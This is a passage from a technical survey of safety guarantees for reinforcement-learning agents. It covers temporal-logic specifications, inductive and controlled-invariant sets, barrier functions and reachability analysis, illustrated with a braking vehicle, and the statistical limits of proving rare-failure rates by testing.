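Another line of work puts the constraint on each state instead of on the total. With a function $h$ that is positive exactly when the agent has failed (for the vehicle, $h = -d$, where $d$ is again the distance to the wall), the requirement is

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

A single penalty $\lambda$ is poorly suited to this because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, it tends to make an agent too cautious in safe areas and not cautious enough in hazardous ones. They therefore train a second neural network that outputs a separate penalty for each state. Such networks had been unstable in earlier work, partly because raising the penalty near a hazard also raises it for safe states nearby. Zhang and colleagues add a term that grows with the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, before the learned penalty has adjusted. They report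 better safety and higher return than the methods they compared against.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, have the agent learn the worst violation still to come:

$$V_h(s_0) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

This value is at or below zero only if the agent never fails from $s_0$ onwards. Where the agent can stay safe, the method picks high-reward actions from those that keep it safe. Elsewhere, it tries to minimize the worst violation. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, it had the lowest cost of the methods compared.

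Both papers assume that each action has exactly one outcome, so their theory doesn't cover the shortcut with its random crash. Both also use neural networks to learn the safety estimates from data. Li and colleagues say that their constraint is hard only in the formulation, and they measured the trained agent's safety by experiment.

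## How is a safety invariant specified so that it can be maintained?

A safety constraint specifies which states an agent must avoid. An agent may satisfy the constraint now and still have no way to satisfy it two seconds later. A designer must therefore specify the constraint precisely and also find a stronger condition that some available action can always preserve.

### Ways to write down a requirement

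The simplest requirements name a failure set $F$, either by label or by inequality. For the inequality, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a *margin function* $g(s)$, which is negative exactly on $F$, like the distance $d$ for the vehicle. The signed distance to the edge of $F$ (positive outside, negative inside) always works as a margin function, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. One function can also cover several requirements, because the smallest of their margins is negative whenever any requirement fails.

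Some requirements concern the order or timing of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such rules. It adds operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". In LTL, "the vehicle never collides" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. With steps of one second, this is

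$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)$$

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the two steps after that.

A formula like this refers only to labels such as "open" or "collision". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls such specifications abstract because they don't depend on the states and actions of a particular model. The same formula can apply to a lorry and a drone, provided that code can determine which labels are true in each state.

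### Safety and liveness

LTL can also express requirements that no failure set captures, such as "the vehicle eventually reaches the loading bay". *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen, from *liveness properties*, which state that something must happen. The loading bay requirement is a liveness property.

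Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite traces, namely those that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$ goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta: \;\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P$$

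Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first part of the trace, up to step $i$, and $\beta$ is any continuation. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite trace $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta: \;\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

One recorded collision is enough to disprove the claim that a vehicle "never hits the wall", but no recording, however long, can disprove that it "eventually reaches the loading bay", because a vehicle that has stood still for a year might set off tomorrow.

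Reaching a target becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. "Reaches the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a run that has lasted 31 minutes without reaching the target can no longer satisfy it. This example comes from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that illustrates its ideas with a delivery drone.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Touch nothing until you reach the bay, and do reach it" splits into a safety part (no contact before arrival) and a liveness part (arrival). The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof needs a condition that every step preserves, while a liveness proof has to show progress, for instance through a quantity that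 keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

Safety rules can support a liveness goal. For example, a drone that must eventually reach its destination can't do so with a flat battery, so "keep enough charge to get there" is a sensible rule, although the drone could follow it without ever setting off.

### Turning a timed rule into an invariant

A safety invariant is a condition on single states, so it cannot directly express a requirement about history, such as "every request is answered within five steps." The same state can occur four steps after a request or when no request has been made. Adding the missing history to the state solves this, as with brake temperature or the number of lives in an Atari game.

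Suppose one answer deals with all the requests that are waiting. The only thing worth remembering is then how long the oldest of them can still wait. A timer $q$ with seven values is enough:

- $q$ is "off" when nothing is waiting.
- When a request arrives and the timer is off, $q$ becomes 5.
- At each later step without an answer, $q$ falls by one.
- An answer switches the timer off, or sets it to 5 if a new request arrives in the same step.
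- If $q$ reaches 0, the rule has been broken, and $q$ stays at 0 for good.

A device like this, with finitely many memory values and a fixed rule for moving between them, is a *finite automaton*. Pairing each environment state $s$ with each timer value $q$ gives a larger model with states $(s, q)$. In that model the timed rule is an ordinary invariant, $q \neq 0$, and its failure set contains every pair with $q = 0$. An environment with 1,000 states becomes a model with at most 7,000.

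The automaton's memory can grow quickly as the rule's time limit increases. If each request needs its own answer within five steps, and one request may arrive per step, the automaton has to record which of the last five steps still have a request outstanding. That takes $2^5 = 32$ values, plus one for failure. With a limit of 20 steps, it takes more than a million.

"Every request is eventually answered" has no such construction, because there is no number from which the timer could start counting down.

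Designers seldom build these automata by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues note that known procedures can check whether an LTL formula is a safety property and convert it into an automaton. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same pairing of system states with automaton states.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The automaton for these rules, combined with a model of the water level, has 602 states.

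The combined rules are stricter than they look because, together with the flow rates, they imply two limits that the requirements don't state. A controller must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres may flow in and none out during the three seconds before it can close the valve again, and the model counts anything above 99 litres as an overflow. The controller must also keep the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

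### Why naming the failure set is not enough

The vehicle has the same problem. With $b = 5$ metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, it has not yet failed, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 30} = 10$ metres per second.

The condition $d \ge 0$ is therefore true at that moment and certain to become false. An agent that checks only whether it has crashed yet will find nothing wrong until it is too late. What the designer needs is an *inductive invariant* $I$, which has three properties:

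1. Every starting state satisfies $I$.
2. If a state satisfies $I$, then every state that can follow it under the given policy also satisfies $I$.
3. No state in the failure set satisfies $I$.

The first two properties imply that $I$ holds at step 0 and, by induction, at every later step. The third property then rules out failure. Safety can therefore be proved by checking single steps, without examining whole traces.

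Lamport used the first two properties in 1977 to prove that two programs sharing a buffer never overfill it. One program puts messages in and the other takes them out. The first program checks that there is room and then, in a separate step, inserts its message. Suppose the buffer has room for ten messages in total. The requirement "there are at most ten messages" isn't inductive, because it could be true when the buffer is full and the program has already passed its check, and the next step would then overfill the buffer. Lamport's proof therefore adds the condition that, between the check and the insertion, the buffer still has room for one more message.

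### The braking invariant

For the vehicle, the stronger condition is

$$v^2 \le 2bd$$

The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2b)$, so the condition means the vehicle has enough room to stop. It implies $d \ge 0$, because $v^2$ is never negative.

To show that full braking preserves it, consider one time step of length $\Delta$. If the vehicle is still moving at the end of the step, its new speed and distance are

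$$v' = v - b\Delta, \qquad d' = d - v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}b\Delta^2$$

Therefore

$$2bd' - v'^2 = (2bd - 2bv\Delta + b^2\Delta^2) - (v^2 - 2bv\Delta + b^2\Delta^2) = 2bd - v^2$$

The quantity $2bd - v^2$ doesn't change, so if it was at or above zero before the step, it still is afterwards. If the vehicle comes to rest during the step, it has travelled $v^2/(2b)$ metres, which is at most $d$. It then stands still with $v' = 0$ and $d' \ge 0$, so the condition holds from then on.

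The exact form of the invariant depends on the model. Some simulators keep the speed constant during each step and lower it only at the end. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle in such a simulator needs 41 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and $2bd - v^2$ falls by 0.25 at every step. The condition $v^2 \le 2bd$ is therefore not inductive in these simulators, but $v^2 + b\Delta v \le 2bd$ is.

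The condition needs only a small change when the road surface is uncertain. Suppose full braking gives a deceleration between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, depending on the surface. With $b = 4$ in the condition, any stronger braking makes $2bd - v^2$ rise, so the condition still holds. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle must then allow 50 metres to stop, instead of the 40 metres required with $b = 5$.

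An action is safe if the state after it still satisfies $v^2 \le 2bd$, so the vehicle doesn't always have to brake. With $b = 5$ and a speed of 20 metres per second, it can coast for a tenth of a second if it is at least 42 metres from the wall, or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the same time if it is at least about 42.8 metres away. At exactly 40 metres, it must brake fully.

### The largest set that an agent can stay in

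The states with $v^2 \le 2bd$ form a *controlled-invariant set*. From each state in such a set, some available action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the environment does:

$$\forall s \in C \;\; \exists a \in A: \;\; \text{every possible next state } s' \text{ is in } C$$

An inductive invariant is defined for a particular policy, whereas a set is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it. For instance, the states satisfying $v^2 \le 2bd$ form a controlled-invariant set, even though they are not invariant under a policy that always accelerates.

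A system usually has many controlled-invariant sets outside the failure set. For the vehicle, one is the set of states with $v = 0$ and $d \ge 0$, since a stationary vehicle can stay where it is. Another is the set of states with $v^2 \le bd$, from which the vehicle can stop in time by braking at half strength. The union of two such sets is also controlled-invariant, because from any state in it the agent can use the action that works for whichever set contains that state. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one, also called the viability kernel or the winning region. For the vehicle, this is the set of states with $v^2 \le 2bd$, since from any other state the vehicle hits the wall even under full braking.

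An agent that must stay in a smaller set of states has fewer actions to choose from. To avoid forbidding any action unnecessarily, Oh and colleagues define the safe actions in a state as those whose possible outcomes all lie in the largest set.

The intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property, as Alpern and Schneider note, but two requirements that an agent can satisfy separately may be impossible to satisfy together. A vehicle can avoid a wall forever by stopping, and on an open road it can keep its speed at or above 5 metres per second forever. It can't do both while driving straight at a wall, even though $d \ge 0$ and $v \ge 5$ both hold for a while. Designers therefore have to compute the largest invariant set for all the requirements at once, because the overlap of the sets for each requirement can include states from which the agent can't keep satisfying them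 all.

### The backward algorithm

For a finite model, an algorithm can find the largest set by working backwards from failure. It keeps a list $D$ of bad states:

1. Put all the unsafe states in $D$.
2. Add every state in which, whichever action the agent takes, the environment can respond with a move into $D$.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In symbols, with $\text{Post}(s,a)$ for the states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$:

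$$D_0 = F, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \forall a \;\; \text{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

The states that the algorithm adds are the dangerous ones.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the algorithm with a drone flying over a grid. Columns are numbered from west to east, and rows are lettered from south to north. In the cells described here, the drone can fly north or east. Either action moves it one cell in the chosen direction or, if a south-westerly wind pushes it, one cell north-east. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building.

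Cell 4A is dangerous because 5A and 5B are part of the building. If the drone flies north from 4A, the wind can push it into 5B. If it flies east, it ends up in 5A or 5B. The article's algorithm finds such cells in its first round.

To follow the algorithm further, suppose 5C is also part of the building and the sky is clear everywhere north of it.

| Cell | Flying north can end in | Flying east can end in | Result |
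|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B, 5B | 5A, 5B | Dangerous (round 1) |
| 4B | 4C, 5C | 5B, 5C | Dangerous (round 1) |
| 3A | 3B, 4B | 4A, 4B | Dangerous (round 2) |
| 3B | 3C, 4C | 4B, 4C | Safe, but only by flying north |
| 2A | 2B, 3B | 3A, 3B | Safe, but only by flying north |

Cell 3A is two columns away from the building, and no move from it can cause an immediate crash. It is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone to 4B whichever way it flies, and from 4B the wind can force a crash. The algorithm finds no new cells in the third round, so it stops.

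The states that remain outside $D$ form the largest controlled-invariant set. The set is controlled-invariant because every remaining state has at least one action that cannot lead into $D$; otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to $D$. It is the largest such set because the environment can force a failure within $k$ steps from every state added in round $k$, so no added state belongs in a safe set.

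The running time is proportional to the size of the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. To keep the graph smaller, designers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the air temperature. According to the article, current tools can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

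A vehicle on a real road has infinitely many states, so the algorithm needs a finite model. Alshiekh and colleagues require that this model allow everything the real system can do. It may allow more, since extra possibilities can only make the result more cautious.

### Nagumo's theorem

For continuous states, the oldest result is Mitio Nagumo's, published in German in 1942 and made available in English by *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024). It gives the conditions under which a system that moves according to a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x)$ stays in a given set forever.

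The system can only leave the set by crossing its boundary. So it is enough to look at the boundary and check that the direction of motion there never points outwards. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the conditions: the set must be closed (contain its own boundary), and the equation must have exactly one solution from each starting state. If the set consists of the states with $h(x) \ge 0$ for a smooth function $h$ whose slope isn't zero on the boundary, the test becomes

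$$\dot{h}(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0$$

For the vehicle, $h = 2bd - v^2$. Under full braking $\dot{h} = 0$, so the vehicle passes the test.

The boundary test requires the equation of motion to have unique solutions, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a controller sets the speed to $\sqrt{2b|d|}$, so that the vehicle slows to zero exactly at the wall. The controller passes the test because the speed at $d = 0$ is zero, so the direction of motion doesn't point outwards. But the equation has two solutions starting at the wall. In one the vehicle stays there, and in the other it moves through the wall, with $d = -\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$.

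When an agent chooses the actions, at least one available action at each boundary state must keep $\dot{h}$ at or above zero. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. A set is *viable* if from each starting state some sequence of controls keeps the system inside the set. The stricter version requires one fixed rule from states to controls that keeps the system inside from every starting state. This version is the relevant one for a trained agent because the agent's policy is such a rule.

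Control engineers study these questions under the name *set invariance*, which Franco Blanchini surveyed in *Automatica*. Jean-Pierre Aubin's book *Viability Theory* covers related mathematics. Many methods restrict the shape of the set to keep computations manageable. An ellipsoid in $n$ dimensions needs only $n(n+1)/2$ numbers to describe its shape, or 55 for ten variables, but the largest controlled-invariant set is rarely an ellipsoid. Bansal and colleagues mention scalable methods of this kind for systems with affine (essentially linear) dynamics.

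### Barrier functions

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, which leaves open how the system should behave on the way there. Early *barrier certificates* imposed $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the field, describes this as stronger than necessary, because the system can then never move to a state with a lower $h$. For the vehicle, the rate of change is

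$$\dot{h} = -2v(b + u)$$

where $u$ is the acceleration, negative when braking. This is at or above zero only when $u \le -b$, so a moving vehicle would have to brake at full strength from the start, even 200 metres from the wall.

A *control barrier function* lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. The definition in *Adaptation for Validation of a Consolidated Control Barrier Function based Control Synthesis* (2022) calls for an increasing function $\alpha$, with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such that every state has an available action with

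$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, the condition guarantees that $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, which never goes below zero. The vehicle's acceleration must then satisfy

$$u \le \frac{\kappa\,(2bd - v^2)}{2v} - b$$

For a vehicle at 20 metres per second and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
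|---|---|
| 200 m | 15 |
| 80 m | 0 |
| 60 m | −2.5 |
| 50 m | −3.75 |
| 40 m | −5 |

Far from the wall, the limit is higher than most vehicles can reach. At 80 metres the vehicle may coast but not accelerate, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A larger $\kappa$ would delay the braking and make it sharper.

The distance $d$ itself doesn't work as a barrier function here. Its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the agent has no immediate control over it. A speed limit proportional to the distance, $v \le cd$, can work only if the brakes are strong enough, because a vehicle at the limit has to decelerate at $cv$. With $c = 0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, that is 10 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver. With $c = 0.25$ per second, it is exactly 5, so the rule is safe for speeds up to 20 metres per second. But the vehicle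 then has to be at least 80 metres away at that speed, twice the distance it needs to stop.

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* addresses the common difficulty of limited controls. Its method starts with the states outside the failure set and adds conditions that remove states until the limited controls can keep the system within the remaining set. This set is controlled-invariant, but not necessarily the largest such set.

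The right $h$ for braking comes from a formula taught in school, but for most systems someone has to find it. When the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial $h$ and a proof that it works in every state.

### Reachability as a game

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the largest set without needing a candidate. It is the continuous counterpart of the backward algorithm, and it treats safety as a game between the agent and a disturbance. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, one aircraft tries to keep the required separation of five miles from another. The second aircraft, whose pilot's intentions are unknown, acts as the disturbance and tries to get closer.

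Let the dynamics be $\dot{x} = f(x, a, w)$, where $a$ is the agent's control and $w$ is the disturbance. For each state $x$, the method computes a value $V(x)$, the lowest margin $g$ that will occur if the agent keeps the margin as high as possible under the worst-case disturbance. The agent can stay safe from $x$ if $V(x)$ is zero or positive, but the disturbance can force a failure if $V(x)$ is negative.

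For the vehicle, the lowest margin is the distance that remains when it has come to a stop:

$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The value is at or above zero exactly when $v^2 \le 2bd$. If the disturbance controls the road surface and can reduce braking to 4 metres per second squared, the value becomes $d - v^2/8$, and the boundary at 20 metres per second moves from 40 to 50 metres. Li, Kim and Herbert's agents learn values based on the same idea, with the sign reversed, but a network estimates those values from data, whereas reachability calculates them from a model.

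For most systems there is no formula for $V$, and a computer has to solve a differential equation backwards from the failure set:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\,\min_{w}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x, a, w) = 0, \qquad V(x, 0) = g(x)$$

This version gives the margin only at time 0, the end of a period that starts at some negative $t$. An aircraft that came too close and moved away again before then would count as safe. Safety analysis therefore uses a closely related equation for the lowest margin over the period. Its solution gives a *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which the disturbance can force a failure within the period.

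The theory requires that the controls and disturbances stay within known limits, and that $f$ is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly with the state. It also lets the disturbance respond to the agent's control at the same instant, so the guarantee covers even the worst disturbance within those limits. The solution also provides a safe policy, which in each state uses the control $a$ that attains the maximum in the equation.

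The method's weakness is that the standard solvers store $V$ on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The simplest useful model of a vehicle moving in a plane already has three variables, two for position and one for direction.

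Bansal and colleagues describe several ways around this. Some systems split into parts that share variables, so a computer can solve the parts separately and combine the results without error. This made exact calculations possible for quadrotor drones with six and ten state variables. When a system doesn't split cleanly, a designer can treat some of its variables as disturbances, which gives a set that is smaller than necessary but still safe. For linear dynamics, a formula gives $V$ at individual points without a grid. Hardware has helped too. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver designed to run in real time on a robot's own graphics processor.

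The methods compare as follows for a system with $n$ state variables:

| Method | What the designer supplies | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Backward algorithm | A finite model with every possible next state; the unsafe states | In proportion to the size of the graph, which has $k^n$ states if each variable has $k$ values |
| Nagumo's theorem | A differential equation with unique solutions; a closed candidate set | One check for every boundary point, and the boundary has $n-1$ dimensions; algebra can sometimes replace the point-by-point check |
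| Control barrier function | A model; limits on the controls; a candidate $h$ | Little for a single state; a search over polynomials of degree 4 involves 15 coefficients for $n = 2$ and 1,001 for $n = 10$ |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model; limits on controls and disturbances; a margin function | $k^n$ values on a grid with $k$ points per variable |

Only the first and last of these find the largest set on their own, and the computation they require grows exponentially. The other two require less computation, partly because someone has to propose the set first.

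### Estimating safe sets from data

Every method in the table needs a model. Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate $V$. Oh and colleagues report that this has extended reachability to problems that grid solvers cannot handle, including walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. However, errors in $V$ matter most where $V$ is near zero. If a network overestimates $V$ by one metre for the vehicle, some states from which a crash is certain will appear safe. Without a proven limit on the error, the computed safe set is only an estimate.

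*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates a *probabilistic* controlled-invariant set directly from recorded steps of an unknown system and tracks the uncertainty. Each state in the set must have a policy that keeps the system in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

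If someone knew the transition probabilities, the set could be computed by repeated elimination. The calculation starts with a set $\Omega$ that contains every state in the permitted region. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the highest probability of staying in $\Omega$ for the remaining steps:

$$p_N(x) = 1, \qquad p_j(x) = \max_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{j+1}(x') \mid x, u\,\big] \quad \text{for } x \in \Omega$$

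Here $u$ is the action, $x'$ is the next state, and $p_{j+1}$ counts as zero outside $\Omega$. The calculation removes every state with $p_0(x)$ below $1 - \epsilon$. Some of the remaining states may have met this threshold only through transitions to removed states, so the calculation repeats with the smaller set until no more states are removed. With $N = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$ in a finite model, this is the backward algorithm, except that it removes dangerous states from the permitted region instead of adding them to the failed ones.

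Since the probabilities are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues estimate each expected value from the data by least squares. They then subtract an error margin, which is larger where there are few similar data points. For any set $\Omega$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $\eta$, every state that the estimate keeps would also be kept by the exact calculation.

The guarantee requires the transition probabilities to be a linear combination of features the designer already knows (the "linear MDP" in the title), and each of the $N$ backward stages to have its own independently collected data. Most importantly, the confidence level applies to a set fixed beforehand, but the repeated elimination uses the data to choose the set. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the final set a *candidate* until a separate argument certifies it. They also describe a practical version that reuses the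 same data and updates the set while the agent learns, which they present as a template motivated by the theory, without the guarantee.

Even a certified set would leave some risk, which adds up over repeated periods. With $N = 50$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set falls from 99% over five seconds to about 37% over a little more than eight minutes.

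Other methods estimate stricter sets from data. Hashimoto and colleagues cite work that computes the largest controlled-invariant set from observed single steps, and work that finds robust invariant sets for uncertain linear systems without first fitting a model. They say these methods also need assumptions that don't come from the data, such as a class of models, a shape for the set, or a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next.

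## Can testing or learning from experience establish a guarantee?

Computing an invariant requires a model of the environment, and nobody has a complete model of city traffic seen through a camera. Without one, engineers can run the finished agent many times and count its failures, or let the agent learn from its failures until it stops making them. Both approaches work well against common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes an enormous amount of experience. For a requirement such as "never crash", no fixed amount of experience is enough without some prior knowledge of the environment.

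### How much testing would it take?

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $N$ trials is about $e^{-pN}$, which drops to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. After $N$ trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/N$. For example, the driving controller that completed 1,000 simulated runs past two obstacles might still fail in up to 3 runs out of 1,000.

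To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most once in a billion hours, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 billion hours. If the agent fails once during the test, even through bad luck, the 95% claim needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated the program as a black box with a constant chance of failure per input and calculated the average test time before the first failure. For software with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, this is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The times are longer than for a one-in-a-billion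 chance of failure per hour because this target is ten times stricter. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's strictest level, but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

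Road vehicles have an easier target because they are usually compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/N$ rule, bounding a fleet's death rate at that level would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

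Commercial fleets have made part of this practical. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver against human benchmarks and found fewer injury crashes. Injury crashes are common enough to compare this way, but deaths are much rarer. Even if none had occurred in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. More driving would lower that bound, but at 25 miles per hour, showing a failure rate of one per billion hours would take 75 billion miles, and the result would apply only to the cities, weather and software versions in the data.

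### Three ways to shorten the test

*Simulation* is the most tempting way to shorten testing, because a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 machines can cover three billion hours of driving in 300 hours. But the result describes only the simulator. If real brakes fade in a way that the simulator leaves out, and this causes one crash in a million hours, three billion simulated hours will not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli doubted that real-time systems could gain much from accelerated testing, since such systems usually use the full capacity of their computers and checking each answer takes time too. Computing has become much cheaper since then, so this objection is weaker for a network that chooses a braking force.

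Another way is to *extrapolate from repairs*. Engineers test a program, fix each bug they find and watch the failure rate fall. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. A straight line through the logarithms suggests that removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough for the ten-hour mission. Even if the trend held that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains an agent after every crash faces the same problem. Retraining also changes the whole network, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again.

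Finally, engineers can *combine several versions* of a program and take a vote among their outputs. As with redundant brake circuits, this gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently. Engineers can feasibly test each version, but not whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

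### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover situations that any competent agent handles. A tester who deliberately searches for failures can find them much sooner. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this at DeepMind on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The starting conditions were the shape of the track for the car and the joint positions for the humanoid.

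After learning to stand over 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. By the $3/N$ rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. There were also too few falls to train a program to predict them.

Uesato and colleagues got around this by using the agent's own past. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training run had already recorded when. From these records they trained a second network to estimate the probability of failure, given the starting conditions and the stage of training. The search then works as follows:

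1. Draw a batch of starting conditions at random.
2. Ask the second network for the failure probability of each.
3. Run the agent only from the starting condition with the highest estimate.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

The predictor can rank starting conditions correctly without estimating probabilities accurately. Suppose the chance of failure is the product of how hard the starting conditions are and how weak the agent is. The predictor can learn from weak agents how hard each set of starting conditions is. If it then misjudges how weak the final agent is, all its estimates are wrong by the same factor, and their order stays the same.

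Uesato and colleagues evaluated five separately trained agents in each task. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Typical speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

A simpler alternative, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. The guided search was far better because it could generalise to conditions that were similar, but not identical, to those that had caused earlier failures.

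The method has successors in autonomous driving. Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations for a vehicle under test. They trained them on only the safety-critical moments of the data, and reported that the resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

If engineers have a model of the dynamics, they can start training directly from the difficult states. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated an ellipsoid of states within which a simplified model of the system can stay, and started training runs on its surface. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, every run would start with just enough room to stop. In a task where a cart balances a pole, 1 of 170 training runs started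 this way broke the safety limits, compared with 154 of 170 runs from random starts.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because failure counts depend on where the runs begin. Cao and colleagues drew the random starts from a box around the ellipsoid, and in four dimensions at least 69% of such a box lies outside the ellipsoid. Many of the random starts were therefore harder than the "worst cases", and some may have been impossible to recover from.

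### From a search to a failure rate

A search deliberately picks hard cases, so its raw failure count says nothing about how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*. If $P(x)$ is the probability of starting conditions $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ is their probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

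Here $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The most efficient $Q$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is the true failure probability. The method uses the predictor's estimate in place of $f$. If that estimate is never zero, $\hat{p}$ is correct on average over many repeated tests, and a bad predictor only makes the method less efficient.

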